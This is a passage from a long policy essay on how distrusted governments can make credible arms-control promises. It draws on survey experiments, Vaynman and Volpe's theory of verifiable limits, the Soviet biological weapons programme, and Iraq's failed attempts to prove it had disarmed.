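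Perhaps, though, neither kind of trust produces the other. Some people expect good faith from strangers more readily than others do, a disposition researchers call social trust. This disposition may lead them to trust their national government, foreign governments and international organisations. If so, a government that became more trustworthy would not necessarily win support for its agreements, because the people who opposed them would still be suspicious by disposition.

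Pew Research Center's *People who trust others tend to support international cooperation* shows that the pattern is widespread. In early 2025 Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and several thousand more in the United States. Among Dutch adults who said most people can be trusted, 71% had a favourable view of NATO, compared with 48% of those who said most people cannot. The German figures for the European Union were 78% and 51%. Trusting Americans were also more likely to say that their country should take other countries' interests into account, even if that meant compromising. The pattern persisted after Pew controlled for age, education, gender and ideology.

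Social trust cannot be the whole explanation, because Macdonald held it constant along with other characteristics and trust in government still mattered. Social trust is also distributed very differently from trust in government. In the United States, 55% of adults said most people can be trusted, more than three times the share who trusted Washington, and Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say so. Many Americans who distrust their government therefore still trust other people, which may be a reason to have people outside the government vouch for an agreement.

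None of these three studies used random assignment, so their findings are correlations, though Macdonald's is the most likely to reflect cause and effect. Aid and NATO also involve less risk than an agreement to forgo a weapon. Someone who distrusts Washington may oppose aid as a waste of money but welcome a limit on what the military can build.

### Whether voters punish a broken promise

Experiments are better evidence on whether promises bind. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2020) asked 2,230 American adults in late 2018 to imagine the future of the Paris Agreement. Under the agreement, countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gases and face no penalty for missing them. A random half of the respondents read that the United States had joined in 2021 and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25% within ten years. The other half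 read that it had refused to join.

Everyone then chose between no new laws and new laws that would cut emissions by 25% and cost a typical household $32 a month. The laws were the choice of 64% of people who hadn't read about the pledge and 78% of those who had. Who read about the pledge was random, so the pledge must have caused the difference, apart from random error. It had an effect among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

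Few of these respondents trusted the federal government at the time. The nearest polls in Bell's series put trust at 18% in December 2017 and 17% in March 2019. Evidently, a widely distrusted government can still change what its citizens want it to do by making a promise. This counts against the argument that low trust makes public promises worthless, although the respondents were judging an imaginary future government and may not have identified it with the one they distrusted.

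The effect has limits that matter for arms control. Tingley and Tomz found that pledges were most likely to create a majority for moderately expensive policies, since most people accepted cheap ones without a pledge and rejected very expensive ones even with one. If voters came to believe that a forbidden weapon was vital to the country's survival, they would probably reject giving it up even if their government had pledged to do so. Promising too much also backfired, because people turned against ambitious policies that fell short of the target. A government that expects to struggle to keep its word would do better to promise a limit it can meet.

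The experiment also did not measure punishment, because respondents said which policy they preferred, not whether they would vote against a leader who chose the other one. They read an explicit statement that doing nothing would violate the pledge, which voters would not get from a government that secretly builds a weapon. If someone else accuses the government, voters have to decide whom to believe, and this is where distrust could matter most. Supporters may trust the government's denial, and most of the opponents who believe the accusation would not have voted for the leader anyway. The audience cost would then depend on a fairly small group who usually support the leader but do not believe everything the leader says.

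Voters might also react to cheating by the other side. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested this with 3,007 Americans and the 3,000 Chinese participants. They randomly assigned participants to receive different information about coal consumption in their own country and elsewhere. Each person then chose five times between two possible climate agreements, which differed in cost, legal force, membership and other features.

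News that other countries were burning more coal did little to reduce support for an agreement. For example, when people learned that Britain's consumption had risen, the chance that they would accept the most popular agreement fell by 12 percentage points but stayed above 75%. Americans who read that China's consumption had risen became keener to include China in an agreement. Chinese respondents hardly reacted to other countries' behaviour, even when Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer left out those who had misunderstood the information.

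This result could help a government keep an agreement alive after a suspected violation, since its public may not force it to withdraw. It could also make violations harder to deter, because a rival need not fear an angry foreign public. The result may not apply to weapons, however. Burning less coal gives a country cleaner air whatever others do, but giving up a weapon while a rival secretly builds one puts a country in greater danger than before, so its citizens have more reason to object.

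Both publics did care about an agreement's terms, preferring agreements that were legally binding and included more of the large polluters. The Chinese placed more weight on legal status and the Americans on China's membership. In China, respondents accepted the best-liked agreement roughly 80% of the time and the least-liked one roughly 25% of the time. In the United States, the figures were roughly 90% and 15%. Negotiators who face a suspicious public can therefore gain a good deal of support through the terms they choose, without first building trust in the government.

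### How foreigners read politics at home

Foreigners can see a country's political quarrels more easily than its citizens' private opinions. In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) tested how such quarrels affect American nuclear credibility, meaning the belief that the United States can deter attacks and will protect its allies. In August 2024 they surveyed about 6,000 people in Australia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States.

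Each respondent read about an imaginary American government in 2028. Webley-Brown and Sukin randomly varied the president's party, whether the president was moderate or very partisan, which party controlled Congress, and whether the public was highly polarised, meaning that the beliefs of Democrats and Republicans were far apart. A highly polarised public reduced the share of respondents with a favourable view of the government by 17.6 percentage points. A very partisan president reduced it by 14.6 points, and having different parties control the presidency and Congress reduced it by 8.7.

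Polarisation had much smaller effects on nuclear credibility. The share who thought the government likely to prevent a nuclear attack on NATO fell by 2.8 points, and the share who thought the American promise to protect allies reliable fell by 5.3 points. People can evidently dislike a polarised America and still expect it to defend them. The president's party made no clear difference to any of these judgements, so electing someone from the other party would not by itself repair the damage. A smaller repeat of the survey in Britain and the United States in June 2025, after Trump had returned to office, gave similar results.

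The descriptions were assigned at random, so these effects are causal, but only for people reading a short description. Respondents first had to learn what polarisation and divided government meant, and they saw reminders of their imaginary government as they went along. In real life most people would pay less attention. Polarisation is also different from distrust. People can trust officials to tell the truth even when their parties disagree about nearly everything, and a united public can agree that its leaders are corrupt.

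A promise to defend an ally also requires different qualities from a promise of restraint. An ally wants to know that the United States will act quickly, and many respondents complained that a divided government would be too slow or too weak to help them. The same slowness might reassure a rival that fears an American attack. Respondents expected a divided government to be slightly more hawkish, by about two points, which is a little evidence against this. But Webley-Brown and Sukin surveyed only Americans and the citizens of friendly countries, and they recommend further studies of political elites and of America's adversaries.

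How long a promise has to last also matters. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick, 2022) reports an experiment with 2,000 British adults. Those prompted to think about American polarisation viewed the relationship between the two countries less favourably, and the prompt harmed their view of America's long-term reputation more than their view of immediate security. Myrick writes that allies do not expect the United States to abandon its existing security commitments. Doubts about its long-term reputation would do the most harm to new, lasting commitments, such as a promise not to build something for thirty years.

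There is much less evidence about rivals. In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang (2024) used a survey experiment in China to examine some of the untested assumptions behind the usual view that polarisation weakens and distracts the United States and so emboldens its adversaries. An emboldened rival would be a different problem from one that doesn't believe American promises. A Chinese planner might think the United States too divided to fight over a distant island and also too divided to keep a treaty for more than one presidency.

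Rivals also watch what a government does at home. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders' domestic decisions can affect their international reputations, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. A domestic decision is useful evidence about foreign intentions if a government with aggressive aims would have been unlikely to make it. Domestic reforms also have a practical advantage over arms control concessions, because their drawbacks usually don't depend on what the rival does. A state that scraps missiles is worse off if its rival does not follow, so two suspicious governments may each wait for the other to move first.

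Between 1985 and 1987, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile, made it easier for persecuted Jews to emigrate and allowed more open public discussion. As a result, Western governments came to trust his intentions more. Most of these steps gave the West little it could have used against him. They were informative partly because a Soviet leader planning a more aggressive foreign policy would have had little reason to take them.

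But a government can reassure foreigners without winning trust at home. In 1958 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, cracked down on his country's Communists, and American officials who had recently compared him to Hitler began to mend relations with him. They cared whose side he was on, not whether Egyptians approved. A government could also lose trust at home by making a concession that reassures its rival. The domestic measures most likely to make a promise of restraint more credible are those that limit the forbidden activity itself, such as a law that lets the legislature examine military laboratories. A rival can read the law and see whether the government obeys it, and citizens who distrust the government have their own reasons for wanting it enforced.

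Anyone judging a promise therefore needs to ask about particular groups, since each can damage a different part of it.

| Whose distrust | What it can damage | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's leaders and planners | Their willingness to hold back in return | Their own military programmes and their response to earlier promises |
| The leader's usual supporters | The audience cost, if they already expect lies or do not care about a breach | Trust among that party's voters, and experiments on broken promises |
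| Opposition voters and legislators | Ratification, and the promise's survival after an election | Trust among the other party's voters, and that party's stated policy |
| Officials and scientists | Obedience to the promise, though their distrust may also expose cheating | Written orders, protection for people who report violations, past leaks |
| Firms | Inspectors' access to private sites | Disputes and contracts between firms and the government |
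| Allied publics | Support for arrangements that must last for decades | Surveys about long-term reliability, not just whether people like the government |

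## Choosing limits that others can check

A distrusted government does best to promise limits that outsiders can check. Whether it can do so depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so being dual-use cannot explain why states have limited battleships and missiles but not cyber weapons. They instead examine two properties that vary between technologies.

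Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical appearance, by how far military and civilian production overlap, by where and how states deploy the finished product, and by how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. Battleships were easy to tell from merchant ships because they had heavy guns and thick armour and shipyards built them differently, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, a state can disguise cheating as civilian activity, so its rival has to monitor it more closely.

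Integration is how widely a technology is embedded in civilian industry and military forces. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's range of uses and what it costs to add another. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn beyond what they need to check compliance, which worsens the transparency–security trade-off. A visit to a drone factory might reveal weaknesses in other military drones, wartime production capacity and the design of a valuable commercial power system, whereas a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

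To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They rated each technology high or low on both properties, with separate ratings for military and civilian integration. When a technology's rating changed over time, they split its history into separate episodes, which gave them 29 episodes in total.

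| Type of technology | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on space weapons before 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Intrusive inspections or a narrow agreement | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
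| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Agreements that restrict inspectors or do without them | 16 | Some agreement in every episode, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Almost no agreements | 5 | None on cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones or later space weapons; one, without verification, on biological weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their account in 23 of the 29 episodes, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. But they graded the episodes themselves, and some of the grades are generous. They count the failure to limit rockets in the 1960s as strong support, although they expect states to overcome that kind of obstacle fairly often. They give motor vehicles the same grade, although states do not seem to have tried to limit them. The case for the bottom row therefore rests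 mainly on cyber weapons, drones, space and biology.

### Silos and fermenters

A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet military used the same boosters and launch facilities. When the two countries discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the United States therefore wanted to inspect space centres as well as missile bases. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

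Over the next few years, space rockets became larger, kept using liquid fuel and took off from well-known centres, while the military moved its missiles into hardened underground silos. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, rather than the missiles themselves, which a state could keep in a warehouse.

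Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets mattered independently of any improvement in satellites. The intelligence reports support this, since in 1962 analysts already knew where the launch sites were but could not tell what they were for. But a silo helps a rival check compliance only if the rival can photograph it, so the agreement probably needed both the change in the rockets and capable satellites.

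Limits on space weapons became harder to check as the technology developed. In 1966 an American report concluded that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned them without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for Moscow to check.

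A fermenter, the tank in which a factory grows microbes, is much harder to judge than a missile silo because drug companies use the same equipment that a weapons programme would need. The organisms are microscopic, and scientists studying a natural outbreak grow them in much the same way as weapons designers do. Making a weapon that spreads disease reliably is difficult, but most of the earlier work could pass as medicine. Stockpiles and delivery vehicles may reveal a very large programme, but most programmes were small, and states hid them inside defensive research.

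Enriched uranium is also hard to judge from outside, but states accepted inspections under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no security concerns beyond the civil nuclear programme. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. A biotechnology company has more to lose, because an inspector might steal the discovery its business depends on.

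### A ban without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons at a time of public anger about its testing and use of chemical agents. In March 1968, nerve agent from an Army test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah drifted into a neighbouring valley and killed thousands of sheep. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) reports that the Army denied responsibility, settled with the ranchers and buried the carcasses. The Army's own investigators had reached a much firmer conclusion about the cause, but their report stayed secret for three decades. American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam brought more criticism from Congress and abroad. In 1969, Nixon ordered the first major review of chemical and biological weapons policy in over fifteen years.

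Public anger probably helped bring about the review, but it explains the outcome less well. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a reviewer questions the writer Ed Regis's suggestion that the sheep deaths influenced Nixon, because a chemical agent killed the sheep and Nixon renounced biological weapons. The reviewer thinks it more likely that American planners feared poorer hostile countries would acquire a cheap alternative to the atomic bomb. That is consistent with Leonard's testimony that the Defense Department itself had recommended giving up the weapons.

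Britain had meanwhile proposed an international ban. Its draft covered research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions from the text they agreed on. The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in April 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons and has no inspectorate. Vaynman and Volpe explain in their online appendix that negotiators left verification out because the Soviet Union would have found the necessary inspections too intrusive to accept.

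The convention is difficult for Vaynman and Volpe to explain, because they expect almost no agreements on technology of this kind. They suggest the United States accepted it because it saw little military value in biological weapons and assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. They also argue that biotechnology companies had too many secrets to admit inspectors. That is less convincing for 1972, since by their own account commercial uses multiplied only after scientists developed a practical method of genetic engineering in 1973. Soviet secrecy and American indifference seem enough to explain why the convention originally omitted inspections.

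The Soviet government decided to expand its biological weapons programme before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, when a top-secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that answered to a military directorate. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes to make drugs and food supplements, so it could easily explain new laboratories and equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the resulting programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind in any country.

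Zilinskas lists the good prospect of keeping the programme secret as one of the six reasons for the decision. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the chance of detection was low and the Soviet leadership knew it. Inspections might therefore have changed the leadership's calculation, though a government planning such a programme would probably not have agreed to them.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to send inspectors. People do catch anthrax from infected animals, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the Soviet programme, attributes the leak to workers who failed to replace a filter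 (Alibek and Handelman, *Biohazard*).

Proof came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. American and Russian researchers then established that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By defying the KGB, the pathologists showed that people inside a closed state can expose a violation, but the evidence took more than a decade to come out, too late to act as a deterrent.

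In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and he ordered the programme to stop. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to the sites. Zilinskas reports that the Russian defence ministry undermined Yeltsin by keeping its biological institutes open and their work secret, and that Russia never provided the promised access. Yeltsin could not make his own officials grant it. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, the government again claimed that Soviet research had been purely defensive.

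Diplomats spent several years negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe date the failure to 2002, when a resumed conference settled for annual meetings.

Their theory fits this episode much better than it fits 1972. By then, suitable equipment had spread almost everywhere, and biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections. Chemical companies had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they were used to government inspectors and had fewer valuable secrets. A government that needs access to private laboratories must be able to persuade their owners to allow it, and the US government had little wish to try persuading the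 biotechnology companies.

### Why Moscow did not believe Washington

Nixon's decision could have weakened the Soviet programme. By the late 1960s some officials in the Soviet defence ministry thought biological weapons were ineffective and, given the country's growing nuclear arsenal, unnecessary. The news that the Americans had reached a similar conclusion may have helped their case. Zilinskas thinks General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, probably responded by telling his colleagues that the United States had lied and had moved the work to universities and private companies.

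To rule out an American biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union would have had to examine a large part of American biology. Because weapons research was hard to tell from medical research, it was easy to hide the Soviet programme and to invent an American one.

American openness gave the Soviet Union more information but did not necessarily reassure it, because a suspicious reader can use what is published to support what he already believes. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college published an article on "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only some populations. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have had official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same of this one. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals accused the United States of having long worked on genetic weapons, and they cited Defense Department budget documents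 as evidence.

Each side also seems to have judged the other by its own attitudes. The Americans had found little use for biological weapons and assumed the Soviet Union would see them the same way. Soviet officials were willing to hide a weapons programme in civilian institutes and readily believed that the Americans were doing so.

The false stories attributed to American intelligence may have encouraged them. Some reportedly went through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA. According to the history Zilinskas co-wrote, as described by the Bangor Daily News, Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they wrongly believed that the United States was making one. If so, one part of the American government was undermining a true and valuable promise made by another.

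The deception probably did not cause the whole expansion, because Soviet scientists and generals had their own reasons for wanting it. Many former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author that China was the intended target because of its large population. The Soviets would still have had that motive if they had trusted Nixon completely.

Alibek's experience also suggests that better evidence might not have been enough, because inspectors can reassure a rival government only if their superiors are willing to accept a favourable finding. He toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and became convinced that the programme had ended, but he recalls that the military at home still wanted a report saying that it continued.

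There is little sign that Americans' distrust of their own government affected Soviet thinking, and Zilinskas does not include it among his six reasons. The Army's denials over Dugway would have given a Soviet analyst a fair reason to doubt official statements, but Zilinskas does not mention anyone using them. The distrust that mattered was between the two governments, and Soviet institutions that benefited from it sustained it.

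### Accusations about laboratories in Ukraine

Suspicion at home could still make it easier to believe a rival's accusations, such as Russia's 2022 claim about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The American support was public, and it paid for safer storage of pathogens and better detection of disease. It came from a programme originally set up to secure weapons and dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union.

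The evidence against the accusation is strong. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Biologists, some of them Russian, examined documents released by Russia and found the sort of samples a public health laboratory would be expected to hold. That September, Russia used the convention's consultation procedure but did not persuade most other members. In November it asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, and only China voted with it.

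However, UN officials also said they had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. A permanent inspectorate like the one negotiators discussed before 2001 could have visited the laboratories and published its findings. Rejecting the protocol protected American secrets but left the United States without an independent body to clear its name.

Russian officials had made similar accusations for years, including about an American-funded laboratory in Georgia, so they did not need to get the idea from Americans. The idea of a weapons programme disguised as civilian research goes back to Smirnov's time. Americans mostly supplied an audience and some useful quotations. When Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, told senators that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she feared Russian troops might seize them, believers treated her words as a confession. About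 a quarter of Americans believed the accusation, though not necessarily because they distrusted Washington.

Such accusations can also make restraint harder in the country that invents them. In a 2012 article, Putin listed genetic weapons among the technologies of the future, and his defence minister promised to carry out the article's plans. Zilinskas found Russian commentators who supported the idea on the grounds that the United States was already developing such weapons.

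### A procedure for picking the limit

Negotiators usually start with the danger they want to prevent, such as a nuclear attack or an engineered epidemic. They then need to find a step toward that danger that a rival can check. Four tests can help them choose that step.

The best objects to limit are large, few in number and hard to move, so that a rival can count them without help from the government it is checking. They need not be the weapons themselves. SALT I, for example, limited missile launchers rather than missiles. In AI, specialised chips are an obvious candidate. If only inspectors can see the object, negotiators should find out who controls the building and whether that person would let the inspectors in.

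A limit is easier to check if both sides would measure it in the same way. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited tonnage, and SALT I limited numbers of launchers. The Biological Weapons Convention relies largely on purpose, and experts can honestly disagree about how much of an agent peaceful work justifies. The limit also has to allow for errors in counting. If a rival can count launchers only to within 5%, a country could exceed a limit of 1,000 by about 50 without being caught. Fifty extra launchers may be tolerable under a high limit, but not under a complete ban.

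**Does the forbidden activity have a signature that civilian work does not share?** Suppose a country has 1,000 lawful laboratories and one secret weapons laboratory, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of weapons laboratories but also in 5% of lawful ones. Inspectors would expect about 50 false alarms, and any particular alarm would have less than a 2% chance of being genuine. A sign that is merely more common in weapons work is therefore of little use. False alarms are especially harmful to a distrusted government, because fewer people will believe its denials.

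Breakout time should be longer than the time a rival needs to notice a violation, agree on what is happening and respond. If satellites pass over a site once a month, analysts take two months to reach a conclusion and the rival needs a year to rebuild its own forces, breakout time has to be at least 15 months.

| Candidate | Visible object | Threshold | Signature | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
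| Missile silos | Yes, by satellite | Number of launchers | Hardened underground sites | Long, because of construction |
| Battleships | Yes, in shipyards | Tonnage | Heavy guns and armour | Usually years |
| Enriched uranium | The plant is often visible, but what it makes is not | Quantity and degree of enrichment | Enrichment far above what power stations need | Shorter as the stock grows |
| Research on pathogens | Rarely | None that is easy to agree on | Little before testing or weapon production | Often short |

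A proposed limit that others cannot check may be worth redesigning. States can keep military and civilian equipment apart, as they eventually did with rockets, although this costs money and gives up some flexibility. They can also limit a later, more conspicuous step, which for biological weapons might mean banning open-air tests and the filling of bombs and warheads. The Soviet Union's dedicated test site, on an island in the Aral Sea, was easier to watch than hundreds of laboratories. Such a ban would not stop the research, but it would make it harder for a military to be sure its weapons worked.

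When no object or activity passes, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make them. Vaynman and Volpe recommend considering this approach for AI because they expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and to have uses almost everywhere. Other states can detect many violations of such a rule without inspections, but only after the harm has begun. They may also be unable to identify the attacker, because an epidemic can look natural and a cyberattack can come through someone else's computers.

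## Deciding how a distrusted government can be inspected

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to disarm it, although Iraq had run no programme to make forbidden weapons for several years. Saddam Hussein's government had repeatedly said so, but hardly any other government believed it. UN inspectors had worked there from 1991 to 1998, with the legal right to go anywhere and inspect anything, and they returned in late 2002. A distrusted government therefore cannot assume that letting inspectors in will clear its name, even when it has nothing left to hide.

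### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Severe economic sanctions would continue until Iraq had verifiably disarmed. Iraqi weapons scientists advised the government to declare everything at once, because it could not hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's powerful son-in-law, instead decided to admit only what he thought foreigners already knew.

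This put Iraq in the position that Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes. Each new admission proved that Iraq had lied before, which made other governments less willing to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. In a 2023 lecture based partly on the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors, Braut-Hegghammer described an early example. Inspectors photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq denied having such a programme, then admitted it within days.

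That summer Iraqi officials secretly destroyed the chemical and biological weapons they had not declared. They burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground, and they also got rid of most of the records. The disarmament was real, but it was impossible to prove later because the inspectors were trying to account for every warhead and nobody could reliably count what had been destroyed.

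By 1992 inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the only remaining task was to account for them. But the CIA had concluded in October 1991 that Iraq was deceiving inspectors mainly to keep the option of resuming its programmes. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgement was sensible at the time, but finds that nobody seriously reconsidered it as Iraq's behaviour changed.

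A hypothetical example shows why further inspections persuaded so few people. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that Iraq has a hidden programme, and that each inspection would find an existing programme half the time. After five independent inspections find nothing, the analyst should lower the chance to about 22%. A second analyst also starts at 90%, but thinks Iraq hides things so well that each inspection would find an existing programme only 5% of the time. After the same five inspections, this analyst should still put the chance at about 87%. American intelligence agencies reasoned much like the second analyst. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies' 2002 conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq's past concealment made the lack of direct evidence unsurprising.

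Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, rejects the common postwar belief that Saddam deliberately left doubt about his weapons to frighten Iran. Researchers have found no such strategy in millions of pages of captured Iraqi records, and the general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later backed away from it. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had "nothing; not even one screw".

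### What Saddam feared and what he could not control

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed the inspectors because their findings could have helped his enemies overthrow him. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough search had to include them, but searching them would also have shown how his guards protected him. Inspectors also wanted to question staff of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, but this was even more awkward because the office was responsible for Saddam's personal safety.

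Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places of this kind. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the transparency–security trade-off was too severe for any deal, and that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war.

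Braut-Hegghammer describes how Iraq's government could not make its officials cooperate with inspectors. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff, telling them that the orders to help the inspectors were genuine and that disobedience would mean war. Some officials still hid documents, including centrifuge designs, and a few buried them in their gardens. Some hoped to profit from the papers, and others were waiting for the regime to fall. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said Iraq had no weapons, and he kept asking them to confirm that nobody was running a programme without his knowledge.

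Political scientists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the person giving the orders depends on people who have their own interests and know things he does not. It got worse when officials tried too hard to look innocent. During the final inspections, instructions went out not to mention nerve gas in any communication. Iraq had none, but the officials feared that a careless remark would count against them. American intelligence also intercepted orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented these to the UN as evidence of a cover-up. According to Helfont, the Iraqi records show that officials were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before.

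Like Coe and Vaynman, Braut-Hegghammer considers Iraq's obstruction poor evidence of continuing weapons work. Braut-Hegghammer also finds it unsurprising that Saddam wanted to protect his residences and security services. They differ mainly over who made the decisions. Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as a single actor that understood the danger of inspections and limited them accordingly, while Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam eventually wanted more cooperation than his officials gave.

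A ruler who fears what inspectors will learn may accept them if they agree to look at less, or if he can be sure that they will not pass their findings to his enemies. These safeguards do little good if the problem is instead that his officials are ignoring him. He then needs to give orders that they believe he means, and to protect anyone who hands over papers that should have been disclosed years earlier.

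Each account fits some years better than others. Fear for the regime explains the confrontations over palaces and security offices in the later 1990s. But by the winter of 2002–03, the Iraqi government was telling its officials to admit inspectors even without Iraqi escorts, and the remaining obstacles were mostly disobedience, missing records and disbelief abroad. Coe and Vaynman's claim that enough access would have prevented the war is therefore hard to accept for those last months.

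*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on attempts to coerce Iraq, places more of the blame on Washington. Saddam came to expect that sanctions would continue whatever he did. As early as August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998, and that October Congress made the overthrow of Saddam official American policy.

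American domestic politics was part of the problem. Lee Feinstein, a State Department official at the time, recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked the administration for any drastic loosening of the sanctions. Iraqi leaders knew this, and one of Saddam's vice-presidents told him that relief was impossible with an American election approaching. The United States was the watching state, and the administration's weakness at home reduced the value of the reward it could offer for compliance, as in the earlier example where the surplus fell from 1 to 0.6.

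The chapter criticises Braut-Hegghammer for attributing too much of the failure to Iraqi mismanagement. Its own explanation is strongest for 1993 to 1998, but it concedes that this does not explain why Saddam let inspectors return in 2002, when he had less reason than ever to expect relief. All three explanations can be partly true, because a ruler who expects no reward will take fewer risks with his safety, and his officials will see less point in obeying.

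The most useful lesson for a distrusted government that wants to disarm comes from Iraq in the summer of 1991, and it is to keep the forbidden stock and the records until inspectors can watch the destruction. The government should also settle what it will get in return before making damaging admissions. Inspectors, for their part, need to report quickly. In early 2003 Iraqi officials investigated foreign allegations about aluminium tubes, magnets and uranium imports and answered them one by one, but according to Braut-Hegghammer the International Atomic Energy Agency took weeks to report the results, by which time it was effectively too late.

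### When upheaval makes agreement more likely

American beliefs about Iraq hardly changed for twelve years. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that volatility in a country's politics can weaken such beliefs and make arms control more likely. She defines volatility as political changes, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or widespread unrest, that are big enough to raise the possibility of a new foreign policy. Other states then become less sure whether the country would cheat, even if they don't think the new leader is better than the old one.

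What the states do next depends on what they believed before. States that already cooperate informally may hedge by writing down their understanding and exchanging some information. States that had no agreement because they expected cheating may risk one, but only with intrusive inspections.

In an invented example, a state gains 30 from mutual restraint if its rival keeps its word. If the rival cheats, the state loses 25 under informal restraint, 20 under an agreement with simple reporting, and 10 under one with inspections, which catch the cheating sooner. Reporting lowers the state's payoff by 1, and inspections lower it by 5. If the state refuses to cooperate, its payoff is 0.

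| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Agreement with reporting | Agreement with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5 | 24 | 21 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 13.5 | 14 | 13 | Reporting |
| 60% | −3 | −1 | 1 | Inspections |
| 90% | −19.5 | −16 | −11 | No cooperation |

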